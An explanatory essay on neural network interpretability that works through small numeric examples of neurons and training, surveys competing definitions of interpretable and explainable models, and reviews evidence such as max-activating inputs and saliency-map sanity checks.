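# What "interpretability" means for neural networks and what has been established about their internals

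## What can be seen inside a neural network, and why is that not yet understanding?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. The input numbers can represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and the output numbers can represent a label or a next word. An automatic procedure called training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program until its outputs are good enough, so no programmer writes the rules that connect input to output. Interpretability is, loosely, the effort to explain what the numbers set by training do. Anyone with a copy of a network can look up every one of them, but nobody can yet explain more than part of how they produce a large network's behaviour.

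### Weights, activations and neurons

A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input, so they change with the input. The computation runs in layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's activations using its own weights and passes on a new list of activations.

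Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a tiny case. Three activations arrive from the previous layer: 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron of the next layer has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and it multiplies and adds:

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

A fixed function, relu, then leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so 0.666 stays as it is. The second neuron has its own weights and outputs 1.57. The third neuron's sum is −3.02, which relu turns into 0. The layer's output is therefore the list (0.67, 1.57, 0). A neuron is a unit with its own row of weights and a single number as its activation.

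The network needs the relu step because two rounds of pure multiplying and adding are equivalent to one round with different weights. Without relu, or some other function that isn't a straight line, a hundred layers could do no more than one. Relu's bend at zero lets the network treat some inputs differently from others.

Researchers also measure directions, which are fixed patterns across many activations. A direction's strength on an input is a single number. For the pattern (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activations above, the strength is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1.57, or about 1.66. The simplest directions are single neurons, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first neuron. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, explain that functions like relu act on each neuron separately, which makes single-neuron directions special and worth studying. A network can still store information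 along directions that mix many neurons.

Where do the weights come from? Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a deep learning system down into an architecture (the fixed sequence of operations), a dataset, an objective that measures how well the network does on the data, and a learning rule. The usual objective is a loss, which is lower when the network does better. A typical learning rule is:

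θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, t counts the steps, and L is the loss. For each weight, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The rule moves each weight against its gradient, and the learning rate η scales the size of the move.

Training is easy to follow with one weight. Suppose the network computes w × x, the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight goes from 1 to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the squared error is 0.64. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, starting from random values and repeating over many steps, and nobody decides what a particular weight is for.

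### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017, or close variants. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models, with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, that add a few components to the transformer. In *LLM Architecture Gallery*, the AI researcher Raschka catalogues dozens of other recent models, most of which are variations on the same design.

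Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a starting list of numbers for each token. That list begins the token's residual stream, a running list that every layer reads from and adds to. In the plain version of the design, the list at the end is the starting list plus everything the layers have added on the way:

h(final) = h(start) + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a(L) + m(L)

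Each a is the contribution of one layer's attention heads, each m is the contribution of one layer's MLP block, and L is the number of layers.

Attention heads move information between tokens. When the model processes a token, a head scores that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and adds information from those tokens to the residual stream, mixed in proportion to their shares. In "Anna dropped the glass and it broke", a head might give "glass" a large share when the model processes "it", which would make information about the glass available at that position.

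The MLP block handles each token separately. It is a small network like the one in Feucht and Bau's example. A layer of neurons computes activations from the residual stream, and a second set of weights turns those activations into an update to add back to the stream. Raschka notes that these blocks typically contain a large part of a model's weights. Many recent models replace the single MLP block in a layer with many parallel ones, called "experts", and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

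After the last layer, one more set of weights converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. If there were only three candidates, with logits 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The program then chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

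Current models depart from this plan. According to Raschka's gallery, GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, and Tencent's Hy4 has four residual streams where the standard design has one. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Kimi K3's layers as reading the residual streams of earlier layers through an attention score, so the simple sum above no longer holds exactly. The same terms for the parts still apply to all of these models, but researchers have to check whether a finding about one model's internals holds for a model with different wiring.

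### What "black box" gets wrong

In the strict sense, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs an observer can record but whose inside they cannot examine. Bereska and Gavves use the term this way, for methods that study only how outputs depend on inputs. They compare such methods to psychology when it had no tools for looking inside the mind and studied only behaviour. The term fits well enough for someone who can use a commercial model only through the company's website.

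It does not fit a model whose weights are public. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the largest of these for anyone to download, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights to process any one token. At two bytes per weight, the file would take up 5.6 terabytes. Reading one weight per second without stopping, a person would need almost 89,000 years to finish.

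Moonshot trained the new model further from its predecessor, and the model card for that predecessor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives the dimensions:

| Part | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Layers | 93 |
| Numbers in the residual stream, per token | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 96 |
| Experts to choose from in a layer | 896 (the router picks 16) |
| Neurons in each of those experts | 3,072 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | about 160,000 |
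| Longest input | 1,048,576 tokens |

All but one of the layers have experts, and the experts the router chooses from contain about 253 million neurons in total. The activations are in addition to the weights. For an input of the maximum length, the residual stream alone, read once per layer, contains about 700 billion numbers, and each new input produces a new set. Other models are comparable in scale to Kimi K3. For example, the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba includes a model with 2.4 trillion weights, 92 layers and 8,192 numbers per token.

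Experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network, which is more than most scientists can do with the things they study. They can also change any number and run the network again, for instance by removing a component (ablation) or by copying in an activation from another run (activation patching). Simon and colleagues call deep learning "famously a black-box learning method", but they also write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden". The two remarks are consistent because a process can be fully visible and still be hard to understand. Simon and colleagues attribute this difficulty mainly to complexity rather than opacity.

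We still lack an account of what the numbers do. For example, the neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 responds mainly to the third activation of the previous layer. That is an accurate and complete reading of its weights, but it doesn't help until we know what the third activation represents, which depends on the layer before, and what later layers do with the result. Someone with a program's machine code but no documentation has a similar problem. Bereska and Gavves describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network's computation into a full specification, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

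### Two networks for one function

One could still ask why the inside matters, if tests can establish what a network does. A function small enough to check by hand gives part of the answer. Take the distance between two numbers, |x − y|, where x and y are zero or more. Network A has two hidden neurons (hidden meaning that they sit between input and output) and computes

relu(x − y) + relu(y − x)

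Network B has three hidden neurons and computes

2·relu(x − y) − relu(x) + relu(y)

Network A is easy to see through. One of its neurons is positive when x is larger, the other when y is larger, and the output adds them. For B there are two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the formula gives 2(x − y) − x + y, which is x − y. If y is larger, the first term is zero and what remains is y − x. So both networks give the right answer for every permitted input. Here they are on two of them:

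| Input | A: relu(x−y), relu(y−x) | A: output | B: relu(x−y), relu(x), relu(y) | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5, y = 2 | 3, 0 | 3 | 3, 5, 2 | 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 |
| x = 2, y = 5 | 0, 3 | 3 | 0, 2, 5 | 0 − 2 + 5 = 3 |

A and B give the same outputs for inputs of zero or more, but their hidden neurons differ. No test on those inputs can tell A from B, so behaviour on them does not reveal the mechanism.

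Because of this difference, the networks can give different outputs when conditions change. At x = −5 and y = −2, where the distance is 3, A still outputs 3, but B outputs 0 because all three of its neurons are at zero. The test results alone gave no reason to expect this, but someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted it. The neuron relu(x − y) occurs in both networks but has a different function in each. If it is set to zero at x = 5 and y = 2, A outputs 0 and B outputs −3.

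A third network could compute ½·relu(2x − 2y) + ½·relu(2y − 2x). All its weights differ from the corresponding weights in A, yet most people would say that it uses the same method. A useful account of a mechanism therefore has to be more detailed than a description of behaviour, which does not distinguish A from B, and less detailed than the list of weights, which distinguishes A from a rescaled copy of itself. How much less detailed is a matter of judgement, and much of the disagreement in the field stems from this.

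### Representation, computation and training

People who ask what is going on inside a network may be asking any of three questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

People may want to know what a network represents, meaning which properties of the input or the computation its activations carry. Network B carries x and y themselves in two of its neurons, while network A does not. Feucht and Bau describe a larger network that sorts photographs by type of scene. One of its units corresponded to snow, and removing that unit lowered accuracy on the "ski resort" class by 9 to 10%.

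They may instead want to know how the network computes its output. Finding snow in the activations does not show which earlier weights detect it, or how later layers get from snow to "ski resort". Likewise, a list of what B's three neurons carry leaves out how B combines them, which is by doubling the first, subtracting the second and adding the third.

Or they may want to know why training produced that computation and not another. A and B both have zero error on inputs of zero or more, so the loss alone does not determine which one training approaches. That would depend on factors such as the number of hidden neurons, the random starting weights and the learning rule. Simon and colleagues want a theory of this process, which they call learning mechanics. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Their theory would mostly predict coarse statistics of training,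 so even a successful version might not explain what a given neuron does. A complete description of network A, in turn, would not explain why training would arrive at A.

Outsiders are also less able to answer this last question than the other two. Only those who have the training data have a full record of training, and companies that publish weights usually keep the data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Some models outside that sample are exceptions, including a Swiss national model whose makers released the weights, the data and the training code.

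## What do people mean by "interpretable", "explainable" and "mechanistic"?

Whether a network is "interpretable" depends partly on the person interpreting it, whereas the questions of what it represents, what it computes and why it learned to do so are about the network alone. Authors disagree about who that person is, what they have to understand, and whether their understanding has to match what the network does. Authors also use the same words for different things, so two people can agree on every fact about a network and still argue about whether it is explainable.

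In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton noted that many researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word. After surveying the literature, he concluded that there was no agreed definition and that the word covered several ideas that needed separate names.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton mainly distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which means getting useful information from a trained model, often without showing how it works. Transparency can concern the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or the procedure that trained it (algorithmic transparency).

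A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters (in a neural network, the weights) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. Network A from the distance example, with its two hidden neurons, is easily simulatable. The time limit is subjective, but people can do so little arithmetic that a model with billions of weights would exceed any reasonable limit.

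A model is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, can be decomposable if each question has a plain meaning, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model that uses anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, because those inputs lack a plain meaning.

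Lipton warns that an intuitive reading of a part can be fragile. His example is the link between vaccination and flu, which can change sign depending on what other inputs the model has. Here is how that could happen with invented figures for 200 people:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people who caught flu | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Younger people who caught flu | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
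| Everyone | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

A linear model fitted to these people using only vaccination status gives vaccination a weight of +0.03, as if it raised the risk. When age group is added as an input, the weight becomes −0.075. Both weights are correct for their models, but anyone who concludes from the first that vaccination raises the risk of flu is mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about vaccines.

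Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution for linear models, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. A model can lack this kind of transparency even if its workings are transparent. Network A is an example, because its rescaled copy has different weights and exactly the same error, so training has no unique best solution to find.

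Post-hoc methods include written explanations, pictures of what a network responds to, lists of training examples that the network treats as similar to the case at hand, and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. These methods are attractive because people can apply them to an opaque model without making it less accurate. But developers who select explanations for how well they satisfy users may end up with ones that are plausible and misleading. Lipton notes that people also give such explanations, for instance when admissions officers attribute discriminatory decisions to "leadership" or "originality". Humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, so if they are interpretable at all, it is only because they can explain themselves afterwards.

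### Definitions that start from the audience

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". This is probably the best-known definition. It is broad enough to cover both sides of Lipton's division, and it does not require the explanation to be true.

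They make up for this by proposing tests of explanations at three levels of realism and cost. An application-grounded evaluation uses real people and the real task. Researchers might have doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and check whether the explanations help the doctors catch errors. Explanations written by other humans serve as the baseline. A human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that don't need experts. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal stand-in for interpretability such as the depth of a decision tree. In their view, this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in is a good one, though it may also suit an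 immature method or a case where experiments on people would be unethical.

These tests differ in how well they catch a false explanation. Asking people which explanation they prefer rewards plausibility. Asking them to predict the model's output catches more false explanations, because a false explanation tends to produce wrong predictions. But it can still miss some. In the example of the distance networks, someone who has learned network A's method could predict every output of network B on the permitted inputs and still be wrong about how B works.

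Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that some systems don't need explanations, such as those that place advertisements, sort mail by postal code or prevent aircraft collisions. Either mistakes there have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem so well that they trust the system without an explanation. The need for explanation arises from what they call incompleteness, when the people building a system can't fully write down what they want from it. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, or put every form of unfairness into a formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty that engineers can calculate, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position.

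In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) aim mainly to understand the world and only secondarily the model. They define the field as the use of models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data", where knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need a different interpretation of the same model. They say an interpretation can go wrong because the model fits the data badly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or because the interpretation misdescribes what the model has learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy.

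One of their cases shows why a third check is necessary. Researchers trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The model was modular, meaning that people could read parts of it independently, and it had a separate curve for each input. One curve showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. This described the model accurately, and the model matched the records, in which asthma patients had a lower risk because hospitals had treated them aggressively. High predictive and descriptive accuracy therefore did not mean that asthma protects against pneumonia. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it would have given asthma patients low priority and withheld the treatment that had kept their risk down.

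### Is an explanation the mechanism or a substitute for it?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes "interpretable" from "explainable". She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know about the domain. For example, it might use only a few inputs, or its output might only rise as a certain input rises. She holds that no all-purpose definition is possible because the right restrictions vary by domain. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that approximates the outputs of a black box.

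Rudin argues that such an explanation can't be perfectly faithful. If it matched the original model in everything, it would be the original model, and people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. It can also match the outputs while using different information. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Race mattered in the simple model, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. She prefers a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences, which she reports is as accurate as COMPAS.

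Her point about matching outputs is sound, and networks A and B are a small example of it. The argument that no explanation can be fully faithful is weaker, because it depends on defining an explanation as a replica. An explanation can leave out detail without being wrong. For example, "It adds the amount by which x exceeds y to the amount by which y exceeds x" is true of both network A and the rescaled copy, though it doesn't give the exact weights of either.

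Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that scientists can learn from approximate explanations as long as they treat them as approximations and test them rigorously. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, goes further and holds that explanations which aren't faithful to a system's inner logic are broadly the right approach. He argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified if the explanation resembles the reasons a person would give for an action and lets them track the system's behaviour. That may well be enough for someone contesting a refused loan. But an explanation can track a system's behaviour without establishing which inputs the system used, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS did.

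*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "explanation" nearly the opposite meaning from Rudin's. Broniatowski reserves the word for an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output. An interpretation, in his usage, relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

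Broniatowski's longer example is a program that recommends rejecting a rental applicant. The explanation is the program's coefficients, the applicant's data and the calculation that put the result below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should establish one. Rudin might call this program interpretable because anyone can read its few coefficients. Broniatowski counts reading out the coefficients as explanation, which leaves most applicants without an interpretation.

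Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use the two words in yet another way. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are. On one established account in the philosophy of science, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. They apply this account to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. The premises are all of the network's weights, the way its parts connect, the numbers in the image and the rule that the image goes into the most probable class. The conclusion, say "dense", follows by arithmetic, and adding more weights would only make the deduction longer. They also apply three other accounts, based on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms, and find that the network is explainable under all of them.

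Understanding does suffer, and it depends on the person. The remedy is interpretation, which they define as something one does to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value |x|. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can replace |x| with x, which is simpler and exactly right for those inputs. Other interpretations replace a complicated function with a simpler one that gives similar outputs.

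Many readers will find it too generous to call trillions of weights an explanation. Prasetya objected by pointing to another philosophical account, in which explanations work by unification, bringing many phenomena under a few patterns, as Newton's laws did for falling objects and planets. Added complexity can spoil an explanation of that kind. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) replied to him in *Interpretability and Unification*. The original article accepts that its view lets in many bad explanations, but the view makes the difficulty clear, which is that we have a true account of how a given output came about but lack one that a person can take in.

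The choice of words affects the argument over whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data whose inputs are already meaningful. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped her team correct the data and improve its predictions. Murdoch and colleagues expect that restricting a model's form will sometimes reduce accuracy on complicated data such as images. Erasmus and colleagues see no trade-off between accuracy and explainability as they define it, but allow that there may be one between accuracy and understanding. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since only Rudin and Murdoch's group are discussing the same thing, and those two mostly have different data in mind.

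### Four hard cases

Definitions often agree on easy examples, so it is more useful to apply them to cases where they might come apart.

The first case is a linear model with 10,000 inputs, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about 28 hours to check one prediction, so the model is not simulatable in practice. It is decomposable if each input has a plain meaning, though the warning about flu and vaccination still applies. The proof that training has a unique solution applies only if there is enough data. With 5,000 training examples and no further constraint, infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. Rudin often treats sparsity, meaning that few inputs matter, as a useful measure of interpretability, because people can handle only about seven things at once. This model is sparse only if nearly all its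 weights are zero. The evidence that sparse models help people is mixed. Erasmus and colleagues cite studies in which people did well with short rule lists and sparse linear models, but Broniatowski cites an experiment in which a model with few inputs did not improve people's predictions and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

A decision tree with 30 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a billion possible endings, but a person could follow the path for any one input in a few minutes. Lipton anticipated this case and suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed to reach a single output. Murdoch and colleagues require that a person be able to reason about the entire decision-making process, which rules the tree out. The tree would let a rejected loan applicant see why they were refused,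 but it would be a poor model for an inspector checking whether it ever refuses people unfairly.

Another case is a network that writes fluent reasons for its answers. Lipton discusses an early version in which one model chose moves in a game and another put the strategy into words. The researchers had trained the second model to imitate what human players said about their own play, so its sentences could be plausible without describing how the first model chose its moves. Today's language models produce the answer and the reasons with the same weights, but that alone doesn't make the reasons accurate. The network meets the wording of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, and it might do well if people rated its explanations. By Broniatowski's standard, the reasons are an explanation only if they describe the mechanism correctly, and someone would have to establish that separately. For Erasmus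 and colleagues, the reasons are an interpretation of the full explanation in terms of weights only if they approximate or restate it.

In the last case, a specialist has worked out a network's exact algorithm, but nobody can follow it without advanced mathematics. The network is interpretable to "a human", as Doshi-Velez and Kim require, though only to a few. Murdoch and colleagues would call the account relevant to mathematicians but not to most users. For Broniatowski, the network is explainable, but the explanation gives a layperson no interpretation. Rudin's definition is hard to apply because nobody restricted the network's form in advance. But an exact and comprehensible explanation would make the original model interpretable by her own reasoning about fidelity.

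The table gives one reasonable set of verdicts.

| Case | Can a person simulate it? | Does each part have a plain meaning? | Is it understandable to a human? | Is its form restricted to make it readable? | Is there an accurate account of the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 10,000 inputs | No | Yes, if the inputs do | Partly | Only if most weights are zero | Yes |
| Tree, 30 questions deep | One decision, yes; the whole tree, no | Yes | One decision at a time | Doubtful | Yes |
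| Network that writes reasons | No | No | The reasons are | No | Not from the reasons alone |
| Network only a specialist can follow | Perhaps, by a specialist | To a specialist | To a few people | No | Yes |

No two rows are the same, and the cases rank differently from column to column. The two simple models do better than the neural networks on whether each part has a plain meaning, but the specialist's network matches them on whether there is an accurate account of the mechanism. The network that writes reasons does worst on that second question but might be the most popular. Lipton recommends that anyone who calls a model interpretable say which definition they are using. Judging by these cases, they should also name the audience and say whether they mean one decision or the whole model.

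### Krishnan's objection

Perhaps people should worry less about defining "interpretability" and more about why they want it. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures it. More importantly, she argues that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified trust or freedom from discrimination, which other methods may achieve as well. Treating interpretability as the goal rules out those methods.

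Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, goes through her cases, one of which is trust. Reliabilism, a respected position in the theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. A well-tested algorithm could justify belief in this way. To find discrimination, people can examine the training data and compare outcomes between groups. When a doctor and an algorithm disagree, experiments on the inputs can show which signs the algorithm responds to, without anyone tracing its calculations.

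Krishnan also doubts that people who ask for a reason want a causal explanation. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison to someone who explains why they gave an answer by describing how their neurons are firing. The description might be accurate, but it would not show whether the answer was a good one.

Much of this is right, since an organisation that can write down what it wants as a test can run that test. Lipton had already remarked that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it without being interpretable. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept, and she allows that scientific discovery and public acceptance may require interpretability.

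Buijsman's best reply concerns individual decisions. An algorithm that is reliable overall may be unreliable on unusual cases. Software can flag a case as unusual, but the flag doesn't show whether the algorithm handled it sensibly. If a doctor and an algorithm reach different conclusions from the same signs, a list of those signs won't settle who is right. We would want to know how each of them weighed the evidence. Buijsman concedes that this doesn't prove explanations are necessary, and that whether they help people catch more mistakes is partly an empirical question.

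The earlier examples strengthen this reply. Networks A and B are equally reliable on every permitted input, and we can tell in advance that B will fail on negative ones only by examining their mechanisms. The pneumonia model was accurate on the records, and the problem would have appeared only once a hospital acted on it. Krishnan could answer that a careful study of the records would have turned up the special treatment of asthma patients, and it might have, if someone had thought to look at asthma. The researchers didn't have to guess, because they could read the curves one by one and notice that this one looked wrong. The strength of her objection therefore depends on how well people know what to test for. It is weakest when problems are of a kind nobody has thought of, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness.

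### What "mechanistic" adds

Chris Olah, an AI researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his group's work from the saliency maps that dominated interpretability at the time. He wanted to recover the algorithm a network uses, whereas saliency maps show which parts of an image the network uses but not what it does with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the saliency maps for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for the label "transverse flute".

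The phrase caught on and its meaning spread. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four current senses, of which two are technical and two are cultural:

- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research explains networks through their causal mechanisms.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, such as its weights or activations.
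- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever comes out of the community that calls itself by this name.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

Suppose a linguist who has no contact with that community trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as grammatical number from a model's activations. The work is mechanistic in both broad senses. It isn't mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, because a probe can find information that the model never uses, or in the narrow cultural sense, because the linguist is outside the community. If the linguist then shows that changing the activations switches the model's verbs from singular to plural, the work becomes mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, but still not in the cultural one.

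In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to make the narrow technical sense exact by proposing four conditions that a mechanistic explanation must meet. It must be model-level, meaning it is about the network itself and not the surrounding system, such as the method for choosing a word from the model's probabilities. It must be ontic, meaning it refers to things that exist in the network and doesn't merely give the listener a feeling of understanding. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning it traces the steps from cause to effect and doesn't just report a correlation. And it must be falsifiable, meaning it makes predictions that an experiment could show to be wrong.

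The specialist's account of the network meets all four conditions, even though few people can follow it. The fluent reasons fail unless someone can tie them to events inside the network. The definition leaves out the audience, which was central to the definitions of Doshi-Velez and Kim and of Murdoch's group. That is sensible for a science of networks, but it means that a successful mechanistic explanation may be of no use to the patient or the judge.

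*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses "mechanistic" broadly enough to include older research on language and vision models. It takes its idea of a mechanism from the philosophy of science, where the word means a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. Biologists describe a mechanism of this kind when they explain protein synthesis. The paper argues that several difficulties in the field come from unexamined concepts, and that philosophers have already worked on these concepts in other sciences.

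One such difficulty is the habit of opposing mechanism to behaviour. Many researchers in the field say their work goes beyond studying outputs, because different algorithms can produce the same outputs. Williams and colleagues reply that scientists find mechanisms partly by studying behaviour closely, especially errors and edge cases. The distance networks support this view, since testing A and B on negative numbers would show that they disagree and give a good clue to the difference inside.

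Researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a network and for the thing in the world that the pattern stands for. Philosophers avoid this confusion by separating the vehicle of a representation from its content. Unclear terms are a more serious problem when researchers look for deception in a model's activations. Before they can say that a detector works, they need to know what counts as deceiving and whether the model has the internal states that deceiving requires.

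Williams and colleagues' most contentious claim is that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. They point out that biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. The best level depends on whether the researcher wants to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Bereska and Gavves, by contrast, write of finding a network's true features, as though only one division could be right.

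The authors argue all of this by example and don't show that research goes better when philosophers take part. They can point to one encouraging case, causal abstraction, a mathematical framework that relates high-level and low-level descriptions of the same network and draws partly on philosophical work about causation.

Even if we accept many levels of description, a description can still be wrong at its own level. For instance, someone who believes that network B works like network A will wrongly predict what happens when an experimenter removes the neuron that the two have in common.

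## What counts as evidence for a claim about a network's internals?

A claim such as "this neuron detects song titles" could mean that the neuron is active when a title appears, that the network relies on the neuron to recognise titles, or that the neuron does one particular job in a longer computation. Each meaning needs different evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw this lesson from neuroscience, where researchers can tell from activity across much of the visual system what category of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how the person will categorise it. Methods that change a network's activations can support stronger claims than methods that only observe them.

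### Inputs that activate a unit

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can run many inputs through the network and examine the ones that activate the neuron most. Any theme these inputs share is a reasonable first guess at what the neuron detects.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most activated a neuron in BERT, a Google language model from 2018. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia sentences, it was most active for historical events introduced by a date. On sentences from novels, it was most active for descriptions of people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each set of sentences would have suggested a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated.

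Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top-ranked. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons and in only 4 of the 29 sets drawn at random, so the patterns were probably real. But they also found one in 27 of the 33 sets from random directions, although there is no reason to expect a random direction to detect anything in particular. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

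Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to two facts about BERT. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences change with the dataset. They recommend checking any label on several datasets. Even then, a list of top inputs leaves out the neuron's weaker responses and doesn't show whether later layers use the neuron.

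### Saliency maps and attention weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter for an output, depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each stage. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it predicted more than 95% of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both tests.

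Maps made with the plain gradient and with GradCAM changed when layers were randomized. Two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

With methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation, because the input itself contributes the outline. If a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a black background pixel x₁ = 0 and a bright object pixel x₂ = 5, the map is (0 × w₁, 5 × w₂). The background stays blank and the object stands out for almost any weights.

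The results of these tests depend on the images used, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A failure is therefore a good reason not to use a method for debugging on images like those in the test, but not a reason to reject it for all images. A pass doesn't show that a map is correct, since nobody knows what the correct map for a real photograph would be.

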